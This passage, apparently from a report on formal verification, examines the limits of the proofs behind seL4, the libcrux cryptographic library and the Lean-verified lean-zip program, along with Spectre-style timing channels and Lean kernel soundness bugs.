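| 13.0.0 | Arm, multicore, with virtual machines | kernel crash | no |
| 14.0.0 | x86 with virtual machines | kernel crash | no |
| 16.0.0 | x86-64 with virtual machines | a virtual machine and its manager together run code in kernel mode | no |
| 16.0.0 | 32-bit Arm without virtual machines | kernel crash | yes, but cache operations are assumed correct |
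| 16.0.0 | Arm with virtual machines | one thread overwrites a register value belonging to another | partly, but switching between threads is assumed correct |

The 32-bit Arm crash shows how an assumption can fail. A program could map a block of memory, giving it an address in a page table, and then remove that page table. Its capability for the block still recorded the old address, which no longer mapped to anything. If the program then requested cache maintenance on the block, the kernel used the old address without checking it. The processor raised an error while the kernel was running, and the whole system crashed.

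This defect was in every earlier version of seL4, and the Foundation rates it critical. To exploit it, an attacker needs more authority than components normally get in systems built with the project's standard frameworks, though a component that manages its own free memory could acquire that authority. The developers had already fixed a cache-maintenance fault on 64-bit Arm. Gerwin (2024) told the project's mailing list that this fault had affected every version from 5.0.0 until 13.0.0. The assumptions page says that people thoroughly reviewed the cache-handling code by hand, but the 32-bit fault survived until 2026.

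The functional correctness proof remained valid because it assumes that cache operations work. This makes little difference to a user whose machine has crashed, but anyone who had read the published list of assumptions would have known that cache handling had been reviewed and tested, not proved correct, and could have decided which components to trust with cache operations.

Extending the proofs has also exposed defects. Version 16.0.0 fixes several that engineers found while verifying the mixed-criticality version. For version 17.0.0, developers audited the code outside the proofs, including code in verified configurations. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation thanks the AI company Anthropic for reporting some of the problems.

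### Timing channels and Spectre

The confidentiality proof does not stop a program from learning secrets by measuring time. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, illustrates the problem with two programs, a spy and a Trojan, which take turns on one processor. The Trojan can read a secret, and the kernel gives it no way to send messages to the spy. They can still communicate through the cache:

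1. The spy reads some of its own memory, which puts a copy in the cache.
2. The kernel switches to the Trojan. To send a 1, the Trojan reads memory that uses the same part of the cache and so pushes out the spy's copy. To send a 0, it leaves that part alone.
3. The kernel switches back, and the spy times a second read. A slow read means 1 and a fast read means 0.

If this happens 100 times a second without errors, the spy can receive a 256-bit encryption key in under three seconds.

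Spectre uses the same kind of measurement against a program that is not trying to leak anything. Suppose the victim contains this line:

```c
if (i < length) y = table[64 * data[i]];
```

The attacker first supplies many valid values of `i`, which trains the processor to predict that the check will pass. Then the attacker supplies a value that is too large. While waiting for `length`, the processor predicts that the check will pass again, reads a secret byte from beyond the end of `data` and loads the entry of `table` that the byte selects. When `length` arrives and the check fails, the processor discards the results, but the entry stays in the cache. The attacker identifies the entry by timing memory accesses, and this reveals the byte.

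seL4's confidentiality theorem compares two runs of the system that differ only in secrets the spy has no permission to learn. It establishes that everything the spy can observe in the formal model is the same in both. The formal model has no cache timing, so the Trojan's two choices look identical to the spy there. On a real processor, one of them makes a read slower. The Foundation lists the assumption that the formal model captures every relevant channel and adds, "We know this not to be the case." The proof covers information that the kernel could leak through stored data, and leaves timing to other methods.

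Researchers have built a defence called time protection. The kernel divides the larger cache between domains so that none can push out another's data. It also clears the small caches at every switch between domains, then waits until a fixed time has passed, because clearing takes longer when there is more to clear. This removes the trace that Spectre relies on between domains, but it does not prevent leaks within a domain. Researchers have tested the defence on Arm and x86 processors and adapted it to RISC-V with extra hardware support.

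Nobody has finished proving that it works in seL4. The original plan was to record every memory address the kernel touches and show that each belongs to the current domain. The specification changed that record in more than 125 places, and this broke more than 685 steps in existing proofs that assumed nothing changed at those places. Sison reported in September 2026 that the team had switched to a simpler approach, proving the invariant that the kernel's references never point outside a fixed set of addresses. The team was still proving this for the abstract specification, and the C code comes next.

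Programs that exchange data are harder to protect. When one domain sends data to another through shared memory, the receiver's reads change the cache, and the sender can measure the change. Copying the data between separate blocks removed the leak in tests but added about 19 to 34 percent overhead per page of memory. The team is now using an experimental RISC-V platform that can clear its cache one section at a time.

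### Attack trials

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. Engineers rebuilt the software of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself, and put the less trusted parts in virtual machines on top of seL4. In 2015, DARPA gave a team of professional attackers six weeks and access to the part of the system that handled the camera. The attackers could not break out of that part or disrupt the flight controls. According to the seL4 team's 2018 account, attacks through the camera software and an infected USB stick compromised some subsystems during a flight test in February 2017, but the helicopter kept flying safely.

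At the 2021 DEF CON hacker conference, DARPA invited visitors to "steal this drone". Heiser reports that no one compromised the seL4-based system.

Like any test, these trials exercised the running machine, including everything the proofs assume. Starting the attackers inside the camera's software was also a fair test of isolation, the property seL4 is supposed to provide. But a failed attack is weak statistical evidence. If one team fails, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance that another equally good team would succeed is still 95 percent. The 32-bit Arm crash bug was in every version of seL4 throughout both trials, and neither trial revealed it, though the drones may not have used an affected configuration.

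The trials also can't separate the benefit of the proofs from that of the design. The engineers had divided the software into isolated components, and an unverified microkernel might have resisted the same attackers. The lack of known functional defects in seL4's verified code is better evidence for the benefit of the proofs.

### Does publishing the assumptions prevent misreading?

The project has tried to stop people from reading too much into the word "verified". In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick warned the seL4 community that inappropriate claims could have serious consequences in real systems. She denied that downloading seL4 guarantees a verified kernel, that a system built on a verified kernel is therefore verified, and that "verified" means no bugs. She also cautioned that other projects use the word for much weaker guarantees.

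Even so, short descriptions by people close to the project tend to be broader than the proofs. A slide by Heiser (2020) is titled "World's Most Secure OS", though it also lists timing channels and multicore use among the limitations. In his 2026 article, he writes that the verification implies "no kernel exceptions, crashes or other undefined behavior". He mentions the proof's assumptions shortly before this, but a reader who remembered only the quoted claim would have been surprised by the crash that the developers fixed four months later.

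In a plain-language summary, the seL4 Foundation also writes that the proofs cover the machine code of "the ARM and RISCV64 versions". A newcomer could easily take "ARM" to include 64-bit Arm, which has no machine-code proof. When Proofcraft announced the 64-bit confidentiality proof in August 2026, it wrote that the kernel prevents an application from learning information without authorisation. Readers have to follow the announcement's link to the assumptions to find out about timing.

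This matters for products built on seL4. The Foundation says on its news page that Atoll, a cloud-hosting platform that the company Neutrality is developing, provides "a mathematical proof of isolation between customer workloads". Timing channels are a particular risk for customers who share a processor, and seL4 has no proof against them. If Atoll runs on x86-64, as most data centres do, it will also need virtualisation features that seL4's published proofs do not cover. Neutrality says it is extending the proofs, and one of its engineers found and fixed the x86 crash in the table above, so it clearly knows that parts of the kernel are unverified, but its customers may not know this.

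There appears to be no public record of anyone dropping a precaution because they thought seL4's proofs covered more than they do. A careful engineer can check a broad claim against the published list of assumptions, and the project's own developers used the list to decide where to look for defects. Work on version 16.0.0 concentrated on testing the assumptions, and the audit for version 17.0.0 continued that work. The list is much less useful to someone who sees only a slogan or a product description, so the people who write those need to name the processor and configuration and say that the proofs don't cover timing channels.

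## Bugs in a verified cryptographic library: the libcrux dispute

Like the seL4 project, the company Cryspen documented the limits of its proofs by listing the verified modules in libcrux, its cryptographic library. In February 2026 Nadim Kobeissi, of the consultancy Symbolic Software, reported that the list marked some modules as fully verified even though Cryspen's build system accepted their proofs without checking them. He also found ordinary bugs in the unverified code around the proofs, and those did more harm to users.

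### Why cryptographic code suits proof

Cryptographic routines are short, consist mostly of arithmetic on fixed-size arrays, and follow public standards that define what they must compute. Mistakes in them are serious and hard to find by testing, because a routine can handle every ordinary message correctly and still leak its key.

One example concerns ML-KEM, the main standard for agreeing on a secret key in a way meant to withstand quantum computers. The recipient decrypts a message, encrypts it again and checks that the result matches the ciphertext that arrived. Das (2026) examined this check in the library wolfSSL, where the version for x86-64 processors compared only 1,536 of 1,568 bytes and the version for 64-bit Arm compared about half. An honest ciphertext matches in every byte, so ordinary tests pass. But an attacker who altered the unchecked bytes and watched the results could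 learn the secret key. Trying to prove that the check covers every byte would have exposed the bug.

### From Rust to F*

Some of libcrux's verified code comes from HACL*, an older library used in Firefox and Linux. Researchers wrote HACL* in the proof language F* and compiled it to C. Cryspen translates the HACL* code into Rust and adds unverified wrappers by hand. For newer algorithms, including ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA, Cryspen's engineers write the Rust directly. They then use a tool called hax to translate it into F*, where they try to prove that it meets a specification.

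Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM*, demonstrate the method on a function that reduces numbers modulo 3,329, the basis of ML-KEM's arithmetic. Ordinary division can take longer for some numbers than for others, which might reveal a secret, so the function uses multiplication and a shift. For an input x, it computes

q = ⌊(20,159x + 2²⁵) / 2²⁶⌋

and returns x − 3,329q. If x is 5,000, then q is 2 and the result is −1,658. The specification permits negative results. It requires that, for every x between −2²⁶ and 2²⁶, the result lies between −3,328 and 3,328 and differs from x by a multiple of 3,329.

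F* first has to establish that no step causes an overflow, the error that broke the binary search in the first section. It then proves that the code meets its specification, with hints from an engineer. The proofs also made libcrux faster, because the engineers postponed the reduction wherever they could prove that a sum stays in range.

The trusted base includes hax, F*, the Rust compiler and a set of handwritten F* files that describe how Rust's operators behave.

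### Bugs outside the proofs

In November 2025 the programmer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different ML-DSA keys from the same seed on two computers. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) explains the cause. Some Arm processors have a special instruction for SHA-3, a function that reduces data to a short digest. On those without it, libcrux ran an unverified replacement that passed the wrong arguments. According to Mondoo, this led to wrong digests, wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures, and version 0.0.4 fixed it.

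Kobeissi then examined Cryspen's code himself and posted a paper on 5 February 2026. The current version, *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), dates from June. It calls the company "CE Labs" and describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, a related library for encrypting messages to a public key. Nine of the vulnerabilities were in unverified code.

One of the nine was a byte-order bug that affected the messaging app Signal. A number too large for one byte is stored in several, and programs that exchange it must use the same byte order. The bytes 1 and 2 mean 258 in one order and 513 in the other. libcrux has separate code for different kinds of processor, and not all of it used the same order. Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, a summary of Kobeissi's paper, explains that the mismatch affected an interface in Signal's post-quantum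 encryption. Users on several operating systems had decryption failures until the bug was fixed. A test that runs both sides of a conversation on one computer can't expose this kind of bug, because both sides use the same order.

Another bug was in hpke-rs. Each message encrypted under one key needs a nonce, a number that must never repeat, and hpke-rs derived it from a 32-bit counter. After 2³² (about 4.3 billion) messages, the counter silently returned to zero and the nonces repeated, which can let an attacker read or forge messages. RustSec's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026) rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and lists version 0.6.0 as fixed. Reaching that limit takes about 50 days at 1,000 messages a second, so most applications would probably never send that many messages with a single key.

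hpke-rs also left out a check that its standard requires, so an attacker who supplied a specially chosen public key could force the shared secret to be zero. Some of the other findings matter much less. One routine cut the number of possible Ed25519 signing keys from 2²⁵⁶ to 2²⁵¹, which is still far too many to search.

### Cryspen's reply

On 12 February Bhargavan (2026), Cryspen's chief research scientist, who helped create HACL*, answered for the company in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He wrote that libcrux's guarantees cover only its verified modules, and that the repository documents which modules are verified and for which properties. People still have to review and test the wrappers, the system libraries, the compiler and the verification tools. Cryspen tested on only a few common platforms and gave no formal guarantee that the compiled program would not leak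 secrets through timing. libcrux was still a pre-release, and he asked anyone considering using it to consult the company.

Bhargavan acknowledged two recent bugs, both in unverified code, including the SHA-3 fault, which he said he had introduced himself. "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code," he wrote, and he invited people to look for some. He added that Cryspen was making its documentation more precise, and that every change to the repository had to pass verification again before engineers merged it.

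He also gave HACL*'s record over nine years. Its 245,000 lines of F* produce 135,000 lines of C and assembly, alongside 1,800 lines of unverified C "stubs". The developers twice found bugs in the specifications, but users more often found bugs in the stubs, such as byte-order mistakes on platforms that the project did not test. The stubs make up only about 1.3 percent of the C and assembly, so their larger share of the bugs is good evidence that the proofs worked, though the record comes from one of the library's creators. The two specification bugs matter more than their number suggests, because the developers had to change the code as well as the proofs, so code with a valid proof had presumably been computing the wrong thing.

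Kobeissi objected that the reply covered only two of the six bugs then public and never mentioned hpke-rs, which had the two most serious ones. Bhargavan had limited his examples to HACL* and libcrux.

### A wrong constant in the specification

Symbolic Software took up Bhargavan's invitation the same day. Its *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) describes three errors in the F* specifications and proofs for ML-KEM.

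ML-KEM shortens a ciphertext by rounding each number, which lies between 0 and 3,328, to a value y of only d bits. To recover an approximation of the original number, the recipient multiplies y by 3,329/2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can round a division by adding half the divisor first and then dropping the remainder, so the correct formula is

⌊(3,329y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋.

The libcrux specification instead had

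⌊(3,329y + 1,664) / 2ᵈ⌋.

The constant 1,664 is half of 3,329, rounded down. It is correct for compression, which divides by 3,329, but someone had also used it for decompression.

| Bits (d) | Compressed value (y) | Correct result | Result in the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 832 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,665 | 2,496 |
| 4 | 1 | 208 | 312 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 11 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The two formulas disagree on every input at 1, 4, 5 and 10 bits, but at 11 bits they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs. Symbolic Software overstates the error when it writes that they disagree on every input at all five sizes that ML-KEM uses, but the specification is still wrong.

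The Rust code used the correct formula, so this error did not affect users. Engineers trying to finish the proofs would have discovered the mistake, because a sound checker would have rejected any proof that the code matched the specification. Symbolic Software argues instead that even finished proofs would only have shown the code to be correct against the wrong definition. A specification error is much more dangerous when the code contains the same error, as seems to have happened in HACL*.

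The second error has the same pattern. ML-KEM multiplies polynomials quickly by converting them into another form, and it has to convert the product back before adding anything to it. The specification left out that step in one place, but the Rust code and the English comment above it both included the step.

### Proofs that the build never checked

Both errors dated from August 2024. They survived because the F* module that connects the encryption code to the specification was on a list of "admitted" modules, whose proofs the build system accepts without checking. Yet Cryspen's status file marked that module "yes" in every column, including correctness.

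The third error was a false lemma, a supporting statement within a larger proof. According to the lemma, 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095, always fit in one bit. An engineer had apparently copied the statement from the 1-bit version, in a change meant to replace an unproved step with a real proof. By default, the build system accepted slow modules, including this one, without fully checking their proofs. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automated job that switched on the full check. The status file again listed the module as fully verified, but a comment at the top of the source file gave its status as "Lax", meaning that F* had not fully checked the proofs.

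This is hard to reconcile with Bhargavan's statement that every change has to pass verification. The automated process may well have run F* on every change, but F* was configured to accept whatever these modules contained.

Kobeissi's paper describes a fourth error, in the ML-DSA specifications. A definition of multiplication multiplied the first number by itself instead of by the second, and the proofs for one set of vector instructions relied on that definition.

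It is debatable whether these are bugs in "verified code". Symbolic Software reports no wrong output from any of the three ML-KEM errors. bshastry compared libcrux's ML-KEM with other libraries in about 10 million test runs and found no disagreement. If verified code means Rust code with a completed proof, the ML-KEM errors do not contradict Bhargavan's sentence. They still undermine his broader defence that users could look up what Cryspen had proved, because the documentation for these modules was wrong.

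Cryspen has fixed many of the bugs in running code. Its hpke-rs advisory, reproduced in Wiz's *GHSA-g433-pq76-6cmf*, credits Kobeissi with reporting the missing check for a zero secret. GitLab's *libcrux-ml-dsa* records a missing limit check in signature verification, which matches another of his findings. Cryspen appears not to have replied publicly in any detail about the specifications and the admitted modules. In March, Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) examined the company's software for secure web connections, bringing the total to sixteen. One of the faults made the software reject 75 percent of valid ECDSA signatures. If each valid signature had an independent 25 percent chance of passing, a test with ten of them would miss this fault about once in a million runs.

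### Five types of failure, and Amazon's library

Kobeissi sorts the failures into five types. The examples here are findings of his that fit each one:

| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| a processor-specific routine differs from its formal model | the SHA-3 replacement on some Arm processors |
| code that calls a verified routine omits a check or mishandles an error | no check for a zero secret in hpke-rs |
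| a specification omits something that users need | ECDSA signatures with a second valid form, which Bitcoin forbids |
| code that joins verified routines together contains a mistake | a step at the wrong point in Ed25519 key generation |
| the specification or the proof is wrong | the decompression constant |

According to Red Sky Alliance, Kobeissi found the same types of gap in Amazon's verified cryptographic code, but Amazon managed them better. Amazon claims to have verified only parts of its libraries. It runs the proofs on every change and keeps machine-readable records of what they cover on each platform.

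Amazon's ML-KEM code comes from an open-source project, mlkem-native, whose documentation warns of possible gaps in the specification, the formal model and the proof itself. The project proves that the C code has memory safety, type safety and no undefined behaviour, but it proves that the code computes the right result only for the assembly. Amazon's proofs would therefore not detect a wrong rounding constant in the C code, whereas a completed libcrux proof would. Amazon set itself an easier goal for the C code and described it accurately. The full proofs cover the assembly, which engineers optimise by hand, and wolfSSL's incomplete comparison was also in hand-optimised code. *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale* (Kostic, Becker and colleagues) reports that the code runs 2.08 to 2.78 times faster on Amazon's Graviton processors.

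Kobeissi also proposes an audit that needs little more than a text search. The auditor looks for annotations and build settings that exempt code from proof, compares the specification with the published standard, confirms that the proofs reach the solver, and checks the public claims against the build settings. This audit would have caught the admitted modules in libcrux without expertise in F*, though comparing the specification with the standard takes some mathematics.

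### Gaps in the translation

Even if F* checks every proof, the proofs are about the translated code, and hax's translation can differ from the Rust program. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* presents five small programs that Kobeissi wrote to exploit such differences. Three passed F*'s full check:

- In an ML-KEM routine, the proof assumes that the program halts if a number overflows. Rust does this in debug builds, but in release builds the number silently wraps round. The difference matters only if some caller breaks the routine's stated input limits.
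- In an Ed25519 routine, the programmer sets a bit to the wrong value and then instructs F* to assume that it is right. This contradiction lets F* prove anything about the rest of the function.
- In a routine for the cipher ChaCha20, the F* library never defines what rotating a number's bits does. A version that rotated by the wrong distances would pass the same check, although published test values would expose it.

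The other two programs failed the full check for a reason Kobeissi considers unrelated. They involve loops with no fixed number of iterations, and F* could prove nothing useful about those loops. Projects that use hax often admit such modules.

These examples are demonstrations, not bugs in libcrux, and the Ed25519 one requires a careless or dishonest programmer. Kobeissi accepts that hax does real verification for arithmetic with stated limits and for loops with a fixed number of rounds. Much of ML-KEM fits that description, but both ML-KEM and ML-DSA also contain loops that repeat until a random value is acceptable.

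### What Cryspen claimed

A 2024 copy of the project's front page, Cryspen's *libcrux*, calls libcrux "the formally verified crypto library", although labels further down give each part its own verification status. Cryspen's *Verified ML-KEM (Kyber) in Rust* says that the company had "formally verified its correctness with hax". In January 2024, Bhargavan and colleagues wrote that they were still finishing the last proofs. The package page for Cryspen's *libcrux 0.0.4* keeps the tagline "The Formally Verified Cryptography Library" above a more careful description, which says that libcrux "includes" verified code and warns that it is a pre-release.

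Symbolic Software also quotes Cryspen as promising "the highest level of assurance". It puts "free of bugs" in quotation marks too, but it isn't clear whether Cryspen used those words or Symbolic Software inferred them.

The taglines are broader than the proofs, as some short descriptions of seL4 are. A wrong status file is worse, because a careful engineer who distrusts a tagline would check that file to find out what the company had proved. This makes libcrux the best-documented case of false assurance among the systems discussed so far. However, the evidence covers only what Cryspen claimed. Signal and Google have used the code, but there appears to be no public record of either testing less because of the word "verified".

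Both sides have a commercial interest in the dispute. Cryspen's business is high-assurance software. Symbolic Software sells security audits, and in May 2026 it released hpke-ng, a competitor to hpke-rs. Symbolic Software (2026) gives the bugs it had found in hpke-rs as a reason for writing the new library. These interests are a reason for caution about how each side describes the bugs, but anyone can check the decompression formula with a calculator.

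### Who checks the specification

Microsoft's SymCrypt library also has an ML-KEM implementation in Rust, which its engineers translated into the proof assistant Lean and verified. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that the work uncovered a wrong run-time assertion, which an outside audit found independently. The proofs also let the engineers delete unnecessary calculations. ML-KEM draws random 12-bit numbers in a loop and discards any of 3,329 or more, so in principle the loop might never finish. The engineers used a property of SHA-3 to prove that the loop always stops, rather than proving only that the result is correct if it stops.

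AI has made proofs of this kind much easier to produce, so specifications now take up a larger share of the human work. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of Signal's code, including its post-quantum encryption. The proofs apply to the machine code for 64-bit Arm processors, so they do not depend on the compiler being correct, but they do not cover builds for other processors. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and descriptions of the processor.

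Language models wrote the assembly code, proofs and specifications for the experimental library Verified Garbage (2026). Its developers, who maintain other widely used cryptographic libraries, reviewed only the specifications by hand. They write that they have "complete confidence" in the assembly but that the library's correctness depends on the specifications. A reviewer who misses an error in a specification, such as the constant 1,664, might also miss it in code written to match, and the proof would then succeed.

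## A compression program proved correct in Lean

AI agents wrote both the code and the proofs of lean-zip, a data compression program. Its main theorem is that decompressing data the program has compressed gives back the original. In April 2026, two months after the announcement, Kiran Gopinathan had another AI agent attack the program. The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it found a buffer overflow in the software that every Lean program runs on and a crash in an unverified part of lean-zip. In July, the proof checker turned out to accept false proofs.

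### Kernel, compiler and runtime

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Mathematicians now use it more than any other proof assistant, and its main library, Mathlib, has nearly 300,000 theorems. Programs and proofs share one language, so Lean programs don't need a translation step like the one from Rust to F* in libcrux.

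A person or an AI writes a fairly compact proof, and Lean's front end expands it into a complete proof in Lean's basic logic. The kernel, a few thousand lines of code, then checks every step. The front end and the AI can make mistakes without doing harm, because the kernel should reject a bad proof wherever it came from.

The theorem about lean-zip depends on Lean's kernel. The behaviour of the compiled program also depends on Lean's compiler, which turns the program into C, and on the runtime, which handles memory and files and includes a good deal of C++. The kernel checks neither the compiler nor the runtime.

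### The main theorem

Kim Morrison works at the Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean. Morrison had Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI, convert the C compression library zlib to Lean. As de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes it, the AI first wrote a readable Lean version, then ran it against zlib's existing tests, and then stated and proved its main properties, all with minimal human guidance. The central theorem amounts to this:

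*For every sequence of bytes d shorter than 2³⁰ bytes, and every compression level k from 0 to 255, decompress(compress(d, k)) = ok(d).*

Here "ok" means that decompression finished without an error, and 2³⁰ bytes is one gigabyte. De Moura attributes the limit to "fuel", a step counter that the AI used in its proof, and he expected that a human engineer would have removed it. The compression format does not require the limit. By June, according to slides from Lean, the caller could set a maximum output size, and the theorem covered all data up to that size.

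The theorem leaves out several things that a user might care about:

- what happens to data that lean-zip's own compressor did not produce, such as a file built by an attacker
- whether the compressed data is smaller than the original, and whether other programs can read it
- how much time and memory the program needs
- how it reads ZIP and tar archives, which bundle many files together
- whether the compiled program behaves like the Lean code

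The theorem would also hold for a compressor and decompressor that returned their input unchanged. So the evidence that lean-zip compresses data, and does so in the format other programs expect, comes from zlib's tests and from separate proofs about parts of the format.

### The fuzzing test

Gopinathan describes his experiment on his blog kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. He first deleted the theorems and documentation, because the agent, also Claude, might have given up if it learned that the code was verified. He also removed an optional link to the original C library. The agent then ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, using tools that detect memory errors as they happen, and completed 105,823,818 runs. It wrote 48 more test files modelled on known zlib vulnerabilities.

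Four inputs caused crashes, which the agent traced to two bugs. The more serious was in Lean's runtime. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, because each array needs a 24-byte header. Sizes on a 64-bit machine wrap round at 2⁶⁴, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum comes out as 23. The runtime reserves about 23 bytes and then reads the file into them as though there were room for all 2⁶⁴ − 1. The same kind of overflow broke the binary search in the first section, but here it lets a program write past the end of the memory it has reserved. Every version of Lean 4 up to that point had the bug, and a 156-byte ZIP file could trigger it.

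The other bug was in lean-zip's archive reader. A ZIP file lists the size of each item it contains, and the reader tried to allocate that much memory without checking the number against the size of the file. A 156-byte archive with a listed size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and stop. The standard unzip program does make this check. If lean-zip had done the same, neither archive would have caused any harm, but other Lean programs would still have been exposed to the runtime bug.

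Gopinathan compares his result with the Csmith study of 2011, which found no bugs in the verified parts of the CompCert compiler. John Regehr, posting as regehr (2026), was also reminded of his own work fuzzing CompCert about 15 years earlier.

The older study is better evidence for the value of proofs. Csmith could detect when a compiler had translated a program wrongly, the kind of error CompCert's theorem rules out. Gopinathan's agent looked for crashes and memory errors, which lean-zip's main theorem doesn't cover. Lean is memory-safe, like Rust, so lean-zip would probably have had few memory errors even without the theorem. The archive reader had no theorems, and the agent found no memory errors in its Lean code either.

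### "For every possible input"

De Moura's February article printed the theorem in full and explained the size limit. He was less careful in his slides for a March lecture, *Lean* (2026), where he summed up the result as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." The proof in the version Gopinathan tested covered only inputs under one gigabyte, and only decompression of the compressor's own output. Someone who read only the slide could reasonably have expected lean-zip to handle a hostile archive.

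Gopinathan's title, "Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug", drew a similar complaint. Readers in an online discussion objected that it implies a faulty proof, when both bugs were in code that the proofs did not cover, as he acknowledges in the article. Others defended the title, arguing that users run the whole program and that someone whose machine has been hacked will not care which layer had the bug.

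Both sides have a point, but the first half of the title is weaker than the second, since Lean had proved only part of the program correct. Gopinathan makes the same mistake in describing his method when he calls the code he tested "purely the verified code". That code included the archive reader, which he later says has no theorems. There appears to be no record of anyone exposing lean-zip to hostile files because of how its makers described it.

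### How the false Collatz disproof passed

Everything so far assumes that Lean's kernel checked the proof correctly. In February, de Moura wrote that machines check such proofs "with no room for error". Carneiro, who is verifying another Lean kernel, recalls that Lean's simple foundations and multiple external checkers were advertised from the start as reasons it would avoid the soundness bugs that affected Rocq, an older proof assistant.

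The July bug concerned inductive types, which a programmer defines by listing the ways to build their values. A list, for example, is either empty or an item followed by another list. A nested inductive type refers to itself inside some other type, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. To handle this definition, the kernel replaces "list of trees" with an auxiliary type that it generates. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that if the surrounding type takes an extra argument that its contents never use, that argument disappears from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked it.

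Ramana Kumar's AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture contained a malformed expression in that position. The expression used a value of one type as though it belonged to an unrelated type, which allowed the proof to derive a contradiction. Gopinathan, who wrote the fuzzing test, reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False" and reported the bug. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, used the same flaw to prove that 0 = 1. Lean reported that this proof depended on no axioms, and its rechecking tool, leanchecker, also accepted it because it runs the same kernel.

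Nanoda, the independent checker that Kumar also got past, did examine the hidden argument, but an unrelated bug let the malformed expression through. Its developers had fixed that bug about a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types was a port of the official code.

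*Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), by a developer of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, argues that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle constructs inductive types from a few basic principles outside its kernel, so a mistake in that construction can't make the kernel accept a false theorem. Paulson admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though few. He also doubts the value of independent checkers, and wrote on 30 July that he knew of no case where one had found an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

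### What nanoda caught in August

More evidence arrived almost at once. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched Lean's kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found several more programming mistakes. De Moura reported on 1 August that nanoda had caught all of them. The release notes of 21 August from Lean (2026) describe further faults, and this time nanoda's record was mixed:

| Fault in the official checker | Effect | Result with nanoda |
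|---|---|---|
| unchecked argument in nested types (July) | a malformed expression gets through | current version rejects the false proof; older version accepted it |
| stored results of equality tests | the answer depends on earlier questions | rejects both known exploits |
| test for whether something is a proposition | an undecided case counts as "no", which skips a safeguard | accepted the false proof |
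| reference counter in Lean's runtime | the kernel uses memory that the runtime has already freed | not affected |

The second fault was subtle and involved the kernel's equality test. The test may fail to recognise that two expressions are equal, which is safe as long as it fails consistently. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal. After matching a with b and b with c, it would accept a and c as equal, even though it would have rejected them if it had compared them first. An attacker could use this to make the kernel build a rule that contradicted its own type.

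The last fault was in Lean's runtime, but it also affected the kernel. The runtime counts the references to each object so that it can free the object's memory when none are left. The counter had 32 bits, and an attacker could make it overflow on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. The official kernel uses the same runtime as lean-zip, so this memory error could lead to a proof of "False". Nanoda doesn't use Lean's runtime, so it was safe.

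These cases partly resolve Paulson's doubt. Nanoda rejected several false proofs that the official kernel accepted, but people were already looking for the bugs, and nobody seems to have discovered one because nanoda rejected a proof. How much a second checker adds depends on how much its implementation differs from the first, and by that standard nanoda was more useful in July than lean4lean.

### A fault that shows up in the axioms

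*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published in September by the security firm Trail of Bits, reported a different kind of fault. Lean's kernel normally works through a calculation step by step. The command `native_decide` saves time by compiling the calculation, running it and accepting the answer as an axiom. Using it adds the compiler and runtime to the proof's trusted base.

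Trail of Bits found a function for extracting part of a text whose compiled code disagreed with its logical definition. Given a request for one byte at an extremely distant position, the logical definition returned an empty text, while the compiled code returned the whole original. Lean could therefore prove that the same result was both empty and not empty, and from that contradiction it could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

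The kernel checked the proof correctly, but the proof relied on a false axiom. A user can see that axiom by typing `#print axioms` followed by the theorem's name. Ordinary Lean proofs use at most three standard axioms, but the output for this one included a fourth, which named `native_decide`. The Lean community's guidelines in *Did you prove it?* recommend checking that a proof uses only the standard axioms.

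Someone who receives a proof from a stranger needs both to check its axioms and to run it through a second kernel. Checking the axioms would not have exposed the July bug, because Kumar's method did not show up in the list. A second kernel gives little protection against `native_decide` if the user lets it accept the extra axiom.

The reader also has to know what statement was proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepts as a well-formed statement but that is false, because it allows all three numbers to be zero. For high-risk cases, Lean's reference manual recommends comparator, a tool that tests a proof against a statement written beforehand in a trusted environment. Comparator alone would not have stopped the July exploit, so the manual pairs it with external checkers.

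### Checking a proof with several kernels

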